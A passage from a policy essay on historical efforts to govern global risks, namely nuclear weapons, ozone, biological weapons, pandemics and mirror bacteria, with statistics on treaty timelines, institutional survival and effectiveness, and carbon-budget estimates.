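The consultants knew that the American monopoly would end, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that the situation would change profoundly in "five to twenty years". Others in Washington were less worried. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium, and an American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, three and a half years after the consultants finished, so of these estimates only Bush and Conant's came close.

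The consultants expected the authority to need "a period of years" to reach full operation, so even if every government had signed at once, it might not have been ready by 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. But that deadline depended on Stalin, since there would have been no test if he had agreed to the plan and kept to it.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress trusted Baruch. Baruch opened his speech in June 1946 by offering "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). He had altered the plan, and under his version violators would face swift punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union would have to allow a survey of its uranium at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

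Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, compared this to a card game in which the Soviets held only two cards, their uranium reserves and their scientific progress, and had to show both before the Americans decided whether to go on playing. Wallace also thought the fight over the veto was pointless, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war without a vote.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. All countries would ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and each would punish its own violators. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council stopped it.

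### Was the window ever open?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the US government would also have revealed targets for American bombers. Many American officials wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, and most looked no more than about ten years ahead. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have changed the result.

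Soviet documents mostly support them. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from November 1946 in which the foreign minister, Molotov, suggested accepting permanent international inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed. But Molotov suggested this because the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for its silence on control, and the commentary warns against concluding that either man thought an agreement possible or desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko had no doubt that Stalin would have insisted on a Soviet bomb.

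Those who think there was a real chance of agreement can point to the months before the Baruch Plan. In December 1945 the United States offered a gentler plan, whose stages did not have to follow a strict sequence, and Stalin agreed to set up the UN commission. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died that autumn, the next Soviet leaders might have been more accommodating. The essay *you need to know about the baruch plan* dates the end of this chance as late as the Soviet nuclear test of 1949, which is plausible only if Stalin might have changed course before then.

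There is fairly strong evidence that by June 1946 it was too late for an agreement on nuclear weapons, but this conclusion depends heavily on what Stalin wanted, and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. The best chance was probably in 1944, when nobody had a bomb yet and an offer would have required the United States to give up less. Soviet spies were already reporting on the project, so the offer would have been less of a surprise, but it might still have built some trust. Churchill and Roosevelt refused to try, and by 1946 Stalin was unwilling.

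Claims that time is short can help the case for war as well as the case for a treaty. According to an audience member at one of his speeches, Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should attack the Soviet Union before it acquired the bomb, because "after that it would be too late". Several American generals also favoured a preventive war. Zaidi and Dafoe say the idea was rejected partly because the public was exhausted and partly because the United States was militarily weak, with only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and little idea where to drop them.

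### Nuclear agreements after 1949

The UN commission dissolved in 1952. President Eisenhower proposed a more modest body in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. It could promote nuclear power and inspect civil plants, but it owned none of them and had no authority over the superpowers' weapons. The American and Soviet arsenals together grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

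The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. Within a year they had installed a hotline and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Their negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958, so the crisis sped up work already under way. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) also took years to prepare. Ireland first proposed limiting the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and China became the fifth country to test one in 1964. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970.

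Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports an explanation by Boudreaux and colleagues for why the superpowers agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 after failing to agree on the Baruch Plan in 1946. The Soviets saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. By the 1960s each side could destroy the other, and both gained from keeping nuclear weapons out of other hands. The arms race ended any hope of international ownership, but it also helped make a different institution possible.

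The NPT did a narrower job than the Baruch Plan was meant to do. Bohr had wanted to prevent the arms race, but after 1949 governments could only manage it. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. The NPT deserves some of the credit, along with American promises to defend allies and the cost of building a bomb. But the world's stockpile kept growing until it reached about 70,000 warheads in 1986, and any of several false alarms might have started a war.

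### The limits of the nuclear analogy

Writers on AI often cite this history. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), a former president of Ireland and a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world has governed global risks before and must do so again.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Proposals in these works include an IAEA for AI, a version of the NPT, and deterrence based on threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects.

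AI differs greatly from early nuclear technology. Governments controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies lead in AI. The economic value of atomic energy was still uncertain in 1946, so countries would have lost little business by giving up national control of it. AI is already used across the economy. Hiroshima had also made clear what the bomb could do, and a comparable demonstration for AI may not come before governments have to decide.

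Verification is harder too. Uranium is radioactive and a nuclear test shakes the ground, but a chip gives off no such signal, and a thief who steals a trained model can copy it without limit. Baker, whose work is included in Hatz's review, thinks, however, that inspectors could reduce the problem to a level of difficulty that nuclear inspectors have handled, if they focus on chips and governments develop the methods in advance.

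Zaidi and Dafoe point out another difference that may matter more than any of these. Once a country can retaliate after a surprise attack, more warheads add little to its security, but nobody has identified a similar plateau for AI. If Boudreaux and colleagues are right that the NPT was possible only after mutual vulnerability, and AI never produces a stable equivalent, the nuclear case gives no reason to expect a second chance after the first attempt fails.

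Some differences make international agreement on AI easier than it was on nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had incompatible economic systems and knew little about each other, while today's great powers know far more about each other. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe also thought that today's powers had less directly opposed interests, though relations between China and the United States since then give that view less support.

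Hatz replies to critics that an analogy can be useful even when the cases differ. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, warn against plans that lock in one country's lead, and make bold proposals easier to discuss. This is a fair defence of studying the history, but it is not much help in judging whether a particular AI treaty would work, because for that the cases must be similar in the respects that made the earlier treaty succeed.

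### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, were drifting up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. One chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that screens out most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss, but the theory predicted a slow decline over many decades, which would cause more skin cancer.

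The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, which was easy because manufacturers could switch to other propellants or simple pumps. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but stopped around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. The problem also began to look less serious. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences projected an eventual ozone loss of about 16%, but in 1984 it projected only 2–4%. When governments signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, they promised to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs.

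Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third, which no model had predicted. The ozone hole surely alarmed ministers and voters, so it probably helped bring about the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, but the negotiators were acting mainly on a theory. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the talks set the hole aside because its cause was unknown. The measurements that tied it to chlorine came out only after the signing.

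Industry's position had changed as well. In 1986 DuPont indicated that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American producers expected new rules at home and preferred a treaty that would bind their European competitors too. The substitutes therefore didn't have to be ready before the treaty, because the prospect of a treaty gave companies a reason to develop them.

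The protocol required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century and gave developing countries ten more years. It would take effect only after at least eleven countries, together accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it, which assured each country that it would not have to make the cuts alone. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out would lose markets. The protocol took effect on schedule in January 1989.

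The economics of cutting ozone-depleting chemicals were unusually favourable. American officials estimated that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion. They also estimated that the country would gain more than $1 trillion over the very long run even if it acted alone, mostly because fewer people would die of skin cancer. Most climate policies and arms control agreements would not bring a country such large gains for acting alone.

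The first version of the Montreal Protocol would not have saved the ozone layer, because CFCs last for decades and would have kept accumulating even with emissions cut in half. But two thirds of the members could vote to tighten existing limits for everyone, without a new round of ratification. In 1990 the members agreed to end the use of CFCs and to help poor countries pay for the change. Compliance is also easy to check from outside a country. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

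The ozone hole still forms every spring, and scientists expect the Antarctic layer to recover only in the 2060s. The thirteen years between the warning and the treaty did harm, but the treaty still helped, partly through luck. The chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If industry had used bromine compounds in refrigerators instead, a hole might have covered the whole world in the 1970s, before anyone knew what to look for.

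### The ban on biological weapons

Governments saw the danger of germ warfare long before they banned the weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited their use but let countries make and store them. In 1968 Britain suggested a separate treaty on biological weapons, because a ban on chemical weapons was proving too difficult to negotiate. The opportunity for a treaty came in November 1969, when President Nixon gave up the American programme. His advisers thought germs were unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons, and they did not want to show poorer countries that a cheap weapon of mass destruction could work.

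The Soviet Union accepted the idea in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members agreed never to develop or keep biological weapons, but the treaty gave them no way to check that others complied. The Soviets rejected inspections on their territory, and Western governments thought the treaty could do without them because they expected nobody to want the weapons much. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the accused country might have a veto.

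The assumption was wrong. The Soviet Union expanded its secret biological weapons programme in the 1970s until it employed tens of thousands of people. An accidental release of anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. By 2001 they had a draft under which countries would declare their most relevant laboratories and admit inspectors from a new organisation. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that inspections would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. The objection had some merit, because a fermenter can make vaccine one week and a weapon the next, and a government can grow a new stock from one small vial.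 But supporters of the draft claimed only that it would make cheating riskier, not that it would catch everyone.

Two months later, somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, killing five people. Even this attack did not revive the stalled treaty, which shows that disasters do not reliably have that effect. In December the United States moved to end the negotiators' mandate, and it spent heavily on biodefence at home.

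In 2022 the members set up a working group on strengthening the convention and hoped it would finish by the end of 2025. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would lead an effort to verify compliance using AI. In 2026 the convention still has no inspectors. The technical problem has also grown, because tools once confined to a few state programmes are now common in universities and companies.

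This case shows the risk of signing a weak treaty early and planning to repair it later. Doing so is better than waiting if governments are reasonably likely to replace a bad first version. The Montreal Protocol's members did so within three years, helped by a rule that let two thirds of them decide. The biological convention's members, who work by consensus, have not managed it in more than fifty years. The convention still has some value. No government now openly claims a right to germ weapons, and the treaty gives its members a legal basis for objecting when a government seems to be making them.

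### The Pandemic Agreement

The SARS outbreak of 2003 prompted members of the World Health Organization (WHO) to rewrite their rules on reporting disease. In March 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, more than twenty national leaders called for a new treaty, and formal negotiations began after a special meeting that December. The negotiators missed their deadline of May 2024. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's members vote, adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. The United States did not take part in the final negotiations, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*.

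The members got that far by postponing the hardest question. Countries that discover a dangerous virus are supposed to share samples and genetic sequences quickly, and they want vaccines and treatments in return. They have reason to worry that they won't get them. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 because foreign companies were using them to make vaccines it could not afford. Under the agreement, manufacturers who take part would make 20% of their pandemic vaccines and medicines available to WHO, at least half of that as a donation. The members left the details to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit sharing", and countries cannot sign the agreement until the assembly has adopted that annex.

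The annex was due in May 2026, but it was not ready, so the assembly gave the negotiators up to another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two competing designs under discussion in July. African countries want the country that provides a virus to keep control of the samples and raw data, with access through a network that WHO coordinates. The European Union wants to connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several kinds of access.

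Both designs include binding contracts, so the disagreement is mainly about when the obligations begin. More than 80 countries, most of them developing, want users to accept the obligations before getting access. Their position is understandable, because they have little left to bargain with once a sequence is public. European and other industrialised countries fear that this requirement would slow early research and drive scientists to other sources. That worry is also reasonable, since days matter at the start of an outbreak.

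Those involved disagree about how much time they have. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called for urgency because the next pandemic was "a matter of when, not if" (Ananthan 2026, *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen-sharing dispute*). In September an EU negotiator warned that "ideological polarisation" could derail the agreement (Cullinan 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). But Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, found that some delegations saw "no reason for Parties to rush", given the stakes, and that positions were converging. After another round in November, the members repeated their aim of finishing by May 2027 (WHO 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

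Even then, sixty countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. If the chance of a pandemic like Covid-19 is 2% a year, the chance of one in the six years from the leaders' call to May 2027 is about 11%. The delay matters, but an agreement that arrives too late for one pandemic can still help with the next, so this is not a closing window in the technical sense. The political window may close, though, as governments forget the last pandemic and turn to other things.

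A less ambitious reform moved faster. In June 2024 the same countries amended WHO's existing health regulations to add a "pandemic emergency" alert level. The changes took effect in September 2025 without each country having to ratify them.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Life on Earth uses mostly one form of each, while a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. It might be able to infect people, animals and plants whose immune systems could not recognise it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not attack it.

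CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes a warning about mirror organisms that 38 scientists published in December 2024. The group included biologists who had hoped to build mirror cells. They thought this was at least a decade away, and called on researchers not to try and on funders not to pay for it unless new evidence showed that mirror life would be safe. Scientists discussed the problem at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025.

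Mirror life was still hypothetical in July 2026, and *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" nobody should create it. That is a much better starting point than Baruch had. No country has a lead to protect, and a mirror bacterium has no obvious commercial use. It is harder to decide which research to ban. Individual mirror molecules could make good medicines, partly because the body's enzymes break them down slowly, but the tools for making them in bulk might also help researchers build a whole cell. A ban on only the finished organism would sacrifice almost nothing, but it might take effect very late. Banning the earlier steps would block useful research.

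In June 2026, scientists were still pressing for a ban or strict limits on mirror organisms (Cara, 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*). In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) described a possible way to detect them. Detection could help enforce a ban or warn of an escape, but only after someone had made a mirror organism.

The 1970s pause on gene splicing is the precedent biologists know best. In 1974, Paul Berg and colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments, although nobody had yet been harmed (Sundaram 2023, *Existential Risk and Science Governance*). As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and matched the strictness of laboratory precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Their recommendations became the basis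 of regulation in the United States and, broadly, elsewhere.

Asilomar was quick because the experts could impose the pause on themselves, and few laboratories then had the necessary skills. It was also narrow, as the organisers left biological warfare off the agenda while the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its programme. Sundaram suggests the scientists may have been trying to prevent stricter rules from outside. A similar agreement on mirror life would bind people who want to be responsible, which may be enough while the work needs rare skills and a lot of money, but would be much less reassuring if the work became easy.

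### What five chosen cases can show

It is hard to learn general rules from so few cases. The effort to protect the ozone layer had cheap substitutes for the harmful chemicals, a small number of producers, trade penalties, an outside check on compliance and a rich country with a strong interest in acting. Any of these might have been essential or unnecessary, and we can't tell which from one success. The cases also influenced each other. For example, the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention included inspectors after seeing what happened to the Biological Weapons Convention, which had none.

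Hindsight makes the outcomes look more inevitable than they were. Someone writing about ozone in April 1985 could have explained convincingly that control had failed because the forecasts of damage were shrinking, DuPont had stopped looking for substitutes, and governments had just signed a convention that set no limits. That explanation would have closely resembled those given for the failure of the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe, aware of this problem, treat the nuclear history as a single case whose outcome one large shock might have changed, and advise readers to learn from how people made decisions rather than from the final result.

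The choice of starting point also affects how fast institutions seem to arrive.

| Institution | Years from an early warning until it took effect | Years from a formal proposal or the start of talks |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 26 (from Bohr's memorandum, 1944) | 11 (from Ireland's proposal, 1958) |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 50 (from the Geneva Protocol, 1925) | 7 (from Britain's proposal, 1968) |
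| Montreal Protocol | 15 (from Molina and Rowland, 1974) | 2 (from the opening of talks, 1986) |
| Pandemic Agreement | at least 24 (from SARS, 2003) | at least 6 (from the leaders' call, 2021) |

Advocates can fairly cite the last column to show that governments can act quickly, or the middle column to argue that everybody should start now, but the two columns measure different things. The longer figures in the middle column are the better guide for a newly noticed danger, because somebody still has to persuade governments that it is real.

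A more serious selection effect is that historians can study only the dangers that people survived. If the Cuban missile crisis had become a nuclear war, or industry had used bromine instead of chlorine in its refrigerants, nobody would be citing the twentieth century as evidence that humanity can act late and still avoid catastrophe. The historical record therefore makes late action look safer than it was, and we can't tell from the record by how much.

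Nobody knows yet how the pandemic annex and mirror bacteria cases will end, so hindsight can't bias explanations of them. Anyone with a theory about what makes control succeed can write down a prediction for both now.

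## How fast treaties are made, how long they last and whether they work

A handful of cases is too few to show how often treaties succeed, but researchers have also collected data on hundreds of treaties and international organisations. These data are fairly good evidence of how long organisations survive, and weaker evidence of how quickly governments agree and whether their agreements achieve anything.

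### From first talks to taking effect

The periods in the table start at the first formal session or draft text, so they are shorter than they would be if they started at a warning or first proposal.

| Treaty | Talks began | Text agreed or signed | Took effect | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 4.6 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969 | April 1972 | March 1975 | 5.7 |
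| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 17.1 |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2.1 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | January 1994 | September 1996 | not in force | 33 so far |
| Kyoto Protocol (climate) | August 1995 | December 1997 | February 2005 | 9.5 |
| WHO tobacco convention | October 2000 | May 2003 | February 2005 | 4.4 |
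| Protocol on illicit tobacco trade | February 2008 | November 2012 | September 2018 | 10.6 |
| Paris Agreement (climate) | May 2012 | December 2015 | November 2016 | 4.5 |

The median is 5.7 years. The eight treaties other than the test ban took 7.3 years on average. Including the 33 years the test ban has taken so far raises the average to at least 10.2. Any average based only on treaties in force understates how long governments take.

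Ratification can take longer than negotiation, as it did for the Kyoto Protocol. The Paris Agreement was ratified faster, partly because it let each country choose its own target and President Obama could join without a vote in the Senate. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 specific states ratify it, and nine of those ratifications were missing after Russia withdrew its own in 2023. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 countries, so no single government could block it.

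A common plan is to agree on general principles first and add the difficult rules later in a protocol. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* counts this as an advantage of the tobacco convention, but warns that negotiations are costly and that any benefits come far in the future. The tobacco protocol took effect fifteen years after governments agreed on the convention. The ozone protocol took effect less than four years after governments agreed on the ozone convention.

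By June 1968, only 138 of the 179 multilateral treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General had taken effect, according to the Union of International Associations. Some of the other 41 were probably just recent. Survival analysis, a statistical method, records unfinished waits as "at least this long" instead of dropping them. *Regional patterns of multilateral treaty cooperation* uses this method to study how 179 countries responded to 245 UN agreements between 1945 and 2018. Data of this kind begin only once there is a text to sign, so they leave out the time it took to produce one.

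### How international organisations die

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2018) examined 561 international organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015, at an average age of 23. All 561 had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. Scholars of international relations have mostly assumed that international organisations rarely die.

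That average makes organisations look more fragile than they are, because it leaves out those that still exist. The share that ended early is more useful to anyone founding a new one. Of the 561 organisations in the sample, all founded early enough to have reached ten years, 47 (8%) ended in their first decade. When organisations ended, their work often continued elsewhere. Successors replaced 61, and 40 merged with or joined another organisation. Only about 110, a fifth of the sample, ended without another organisation formally taking over, because their members dissolved them, their treaties expired or they fell into disuse.

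International organisations tend to die in waves, with 29% of existing ones dying in the 1940s compared with 5% in the 1980s. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni examined the 47 that existed when the First World War began. By 1929, nine of the twelve European organisations had died, but only four of the 25 global ones. Both security organisations had died, while 17 of the 19 technical ones survived. The Universal Postal Union and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures still operate.

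A statistical model of 553 of the organisations shows a similar pattern. If we count only deaths without a successor or merger, security organisations had about 1.8 times the risk of death of economic ones, and technical organisations had about half the risk of economic ones. Organisations with more members also had a lower risk, though this may be partly because successful organisations attract members. An agency that counts AI chips or inspects laboratories would have technical methods and a security purpose, so it's hard to know which group it would resemble. An arms inspectorate is most vulnerable to a quarrel between great powers when they need it most, whereas the postal union had little to do with the causes of the war.

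Well-known organisations are more likely to survive. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 deaths of major ones since 1815. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that the risk of death rises when several members leave, but that the departure of a region's dominant country can prompt reforms that strengthen the organisation.

### Organisations that exist but do little

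An international organisation can survive without achieving much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined 70 international organisations that promote free trade among their members and classed about 52% as alive, 38% as "zombies" and 10% as dead. A zombie still holds meetings but makes little progress towards its goals.

To measure progress, Gray estimated how much an organisation's members would trade given the size of their economies, the distance between them, and whether they share a border, a language or a colonial history. If they traded less than this, Gray classed the organisation as a zombie. The test is rough, because members may trade little for reasons the organisation cannot change. It also misses organisations that change purpose, such as the Economic Community of West African States, which achieved little in trade but went on to build what many regard as Africa's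 most effective peacekeeping system.

Gray argues that organisations become zombies when they can't attract good staff or don't let their staff act independently. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM put its headquarters in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was fairly prosperous. Guyana later became one of the poorest countries in the region, with a high rate of violent crime, and CARICOM struggled to fill senior posts. Hiring would be even harder for a new inspectorate that had to compete for AI engineers with the companies it inspected.

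An inactive organisation can still be worth keeping. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, points out that continued meetings can preserve legal authority and experience until political conditions change. That would help with a danger decades away, but much less if the chance to act passes while the organisation is dormant.

### Do treaties achieve their aims?

In 2022, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies) of the effects of treaties across all fields. Poirier told Nautilus in *Do International Treaties Work?* that they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, of which 82 gave enough detail to combine. Their analysis covered 53 treaties.

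In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved what governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. The worst results were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which studies associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

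Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results. A treaty has enforcement if a court, committee or other legal authority can impose a specific penalty, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that, outside trade and finance, future treaties without enforcement are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort".

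This fits Barrett's argument that countries have to punish free riders, but the evidence isn't strong enough to establish it. Governments choose which treaties to give penalties, and they may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply. If so, adding penalties to an unpopular treaty would drive countries away without improving anyone's behaviour. The finding on oversight is also a poor guide to arms inspections, because oversight of a human rights treaty often means a committee reading governments' reports on themselves, whereas an arms inspector can open a building at a day's notice.

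The way the researchers combined the studies causes another problem. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and pollution, they converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A study that finds a 2% improvement with a standard error of 1% scores 2, while one that finds a 20% improvement with a standard error of 20% scores only 1. The score therefore depends on both the size of the effect and how precisely researchers measured it, so a treaty may have had an important effect even if the analysis found no measurable one.

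Researchers also disagree about how to separate a treaty's effect from the kind of country that joins. Jana von Stein argued that countries that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against certain currency restrictions already differed from those that didn't, so the treaty mostly screened its members. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replies that a treaty can both screen and constrain countries, and that selection explains little of the gap between the two sides' estimates. Separating the two effects is harder for treaties against global dangers. Nearly every country belongs to the Montreal Protocol, so there are hardly any outsiders to compare with its members, and any outsider would benefit from the same ozone layer.

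Surprisingly, studies that measured a treaty's effect from signing found the largest improvements. Hoffman reports much smaller effects from ratification and none from entry into force. Poirier thinks negotiations may change behaviour through public attention and contact between officials. If so, the long wait for ratification matters less than the table suggests, and the test ban may restrain governments even though it isn't in force. But this can't help a treaty that depends on inspectors, because they have no right of entry until the treaty applies.

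### Which catastrophic risks have rules

Rhodes and Kemp made their inventory of rules against catastrophic risks in 2019. Governments have done more about AI since then, but the inventory is still useful for seeing which problems attracted institutions.

| Risk | What existed in 2019 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Many treaties and an inspection agency | Little preparation for the aftermath |
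| Biological weapons and pandemics | A weapons ban, health regulations and disease surveillance | No verification of the ban, and weak national capacity to contain outbreaks |
| Climate change | A framework treaty and two further agreements | No mechanism for responding to tipping points |
| Solar geoengineering | A non-binding moratorium | Almost no binding rules on research or use |
| AI | Voluntary principles and work by experts | No treaty on human-level AI, and almost nothing on cyberwarfare |
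| Asteroids | Shared monitoring and warning | Little preparation for an impact |
| Super-volcanoes | Networks of scientists | No global body in charge and no standard alert levels |

The number of treaties is a poor measure of protection. One database lists about 1,300 multilateral environmental agreements, yet Rhodes and Kemp found that nitrogen and phosphorus pollution was largely neglected. No central body was responsible for foreseeing catastrophic risks or coordinating the response to them.

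Governments have not always dealt with the most likely dangers first. Rhodes and Kemp estimate that a super-volcanic eruption happens about once every 17,000 years and a globally catastrophic asteroid impact once every several hundred thousand, but international arrangements for asteroids are much better. This is probably because space agencies can find an asteroid early and perhaps deflect it, whereas nobody can stop an eruption.

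### The treaties that are missing

These statistics mislead mainly because they leave out treaties that governments never concluded. They include no ratification time for the Baruch Plan and no measured effect for the failed inspection protocol for biological weapons. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-backed forum in Geneva, agreed to negotiate a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, but the proposed treaty still has no text.

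Governments also tend to reach agreement first on the easier problems. Suppose there are 40 easy problems, of which 80% lead to a treaty after four years, and 60 hard ones, of which 10% lead to a treaty after twelve. A researcher would find 38 treaties, 32 of them on easy problems, and calculate an average wait of 5.3 years. But a treaty on a hard problem would take more than twice that long, and 90% of hard problems would never lead to one.

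The bias in estimates of effect is harder to predict. If countries mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, as Barrett's model implies, the average treaty will achieve little, even if a demanding one would work. Countries might therefore be less likely to adopt a strict agreement on AI or mirror bacteria than an average treaty, but the strict agreement might be more effective if they did.

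### What the averages imply for a new institution

A new inspection agency that was running within two years of the first talks would be faster than any treaty in the table. The best reason to expect such speed is a small number of parties. The United States and Russia began negotiating the New START nuclear treaty in May 2009, it took effect in February 2011, and inspections started that April. But they were replacing an inspection system they had already run for fifteen years, and China and the United States have nothing comparable for AI.

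In the earlier model, the point of no return has a 10% chance of arriving each year. Under that assumption, if governments start now, an institution that takes four years to build has a 67% chance of being ready in time. At the table's median of 5.7 years, the chance is 57%, and at ten years it is 37%. These figures assume that the talks succeed. If only half of such negotiations produce a treaty, the 57% falls to 28%, so the failed negotiations missing from the data may matter more than the speed of the successful ones.

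More than nine in ten organisations lasted a decade, which should reassure most founders. The meta-analysis deserves less weight in judging a particular proposal. It is a good reason to ask what happens to a country that cheats, but we can learn little from a treaty on children's rights about whether inspectors can count chips in a data centre.

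## Physical and technical signs that a window is closing

Past treaties took a median of 5.7 years from first talks to taking effect. Whether that is fast enough depends on how much time is left. Scientists estimate the time left for climate change every year, but researchers have only partial measurements for AI.

### The carbon budget

The remaining carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming reaches a chosen limit. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts the budget for 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes. It projects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes this year, including 5.1 billion from deforestation and other changes in land use. At that rate the budget will last about three and a half years.

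This calculation assumes that emissions stay level and then stop overnight. If they fell to zero in a straight line, the budget would last twice as long, almost seven years. Waiting a year would use 43.3 billion tonnes and leave less than five years for the same decline. No large economy plans to reach zero that soon. The window for staying below 1.5°C has therefore almost certainly closed, although some of the budget is left.

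Even this deadline is uncertain. The IGCC's *Summary of Key Findings* (2026), from a group of scientists who update the main climate indicators each year, puts the remaining carbon budget at 130 billion tonnes of CO2 from the start of 2026. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* explains that this budget gives a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C. For an 83% chance, the budget is 30 billion tonnes, which the world has already emitted this year. The central estimate was also 130 billion tonnes a year earlier, even though people emitted about 42 billion tonnes in between, because human-caused warming had risen less than scientists expected.

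A falling indicator can also be misleading. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) attributes most of this year's 0.4% fall in fossil emissions to the oil shock from the Iran conflict. That part of the fall could reverse when oil supplies recover, whereas the growth of solar power, wind power and electric cars is more likely to last.

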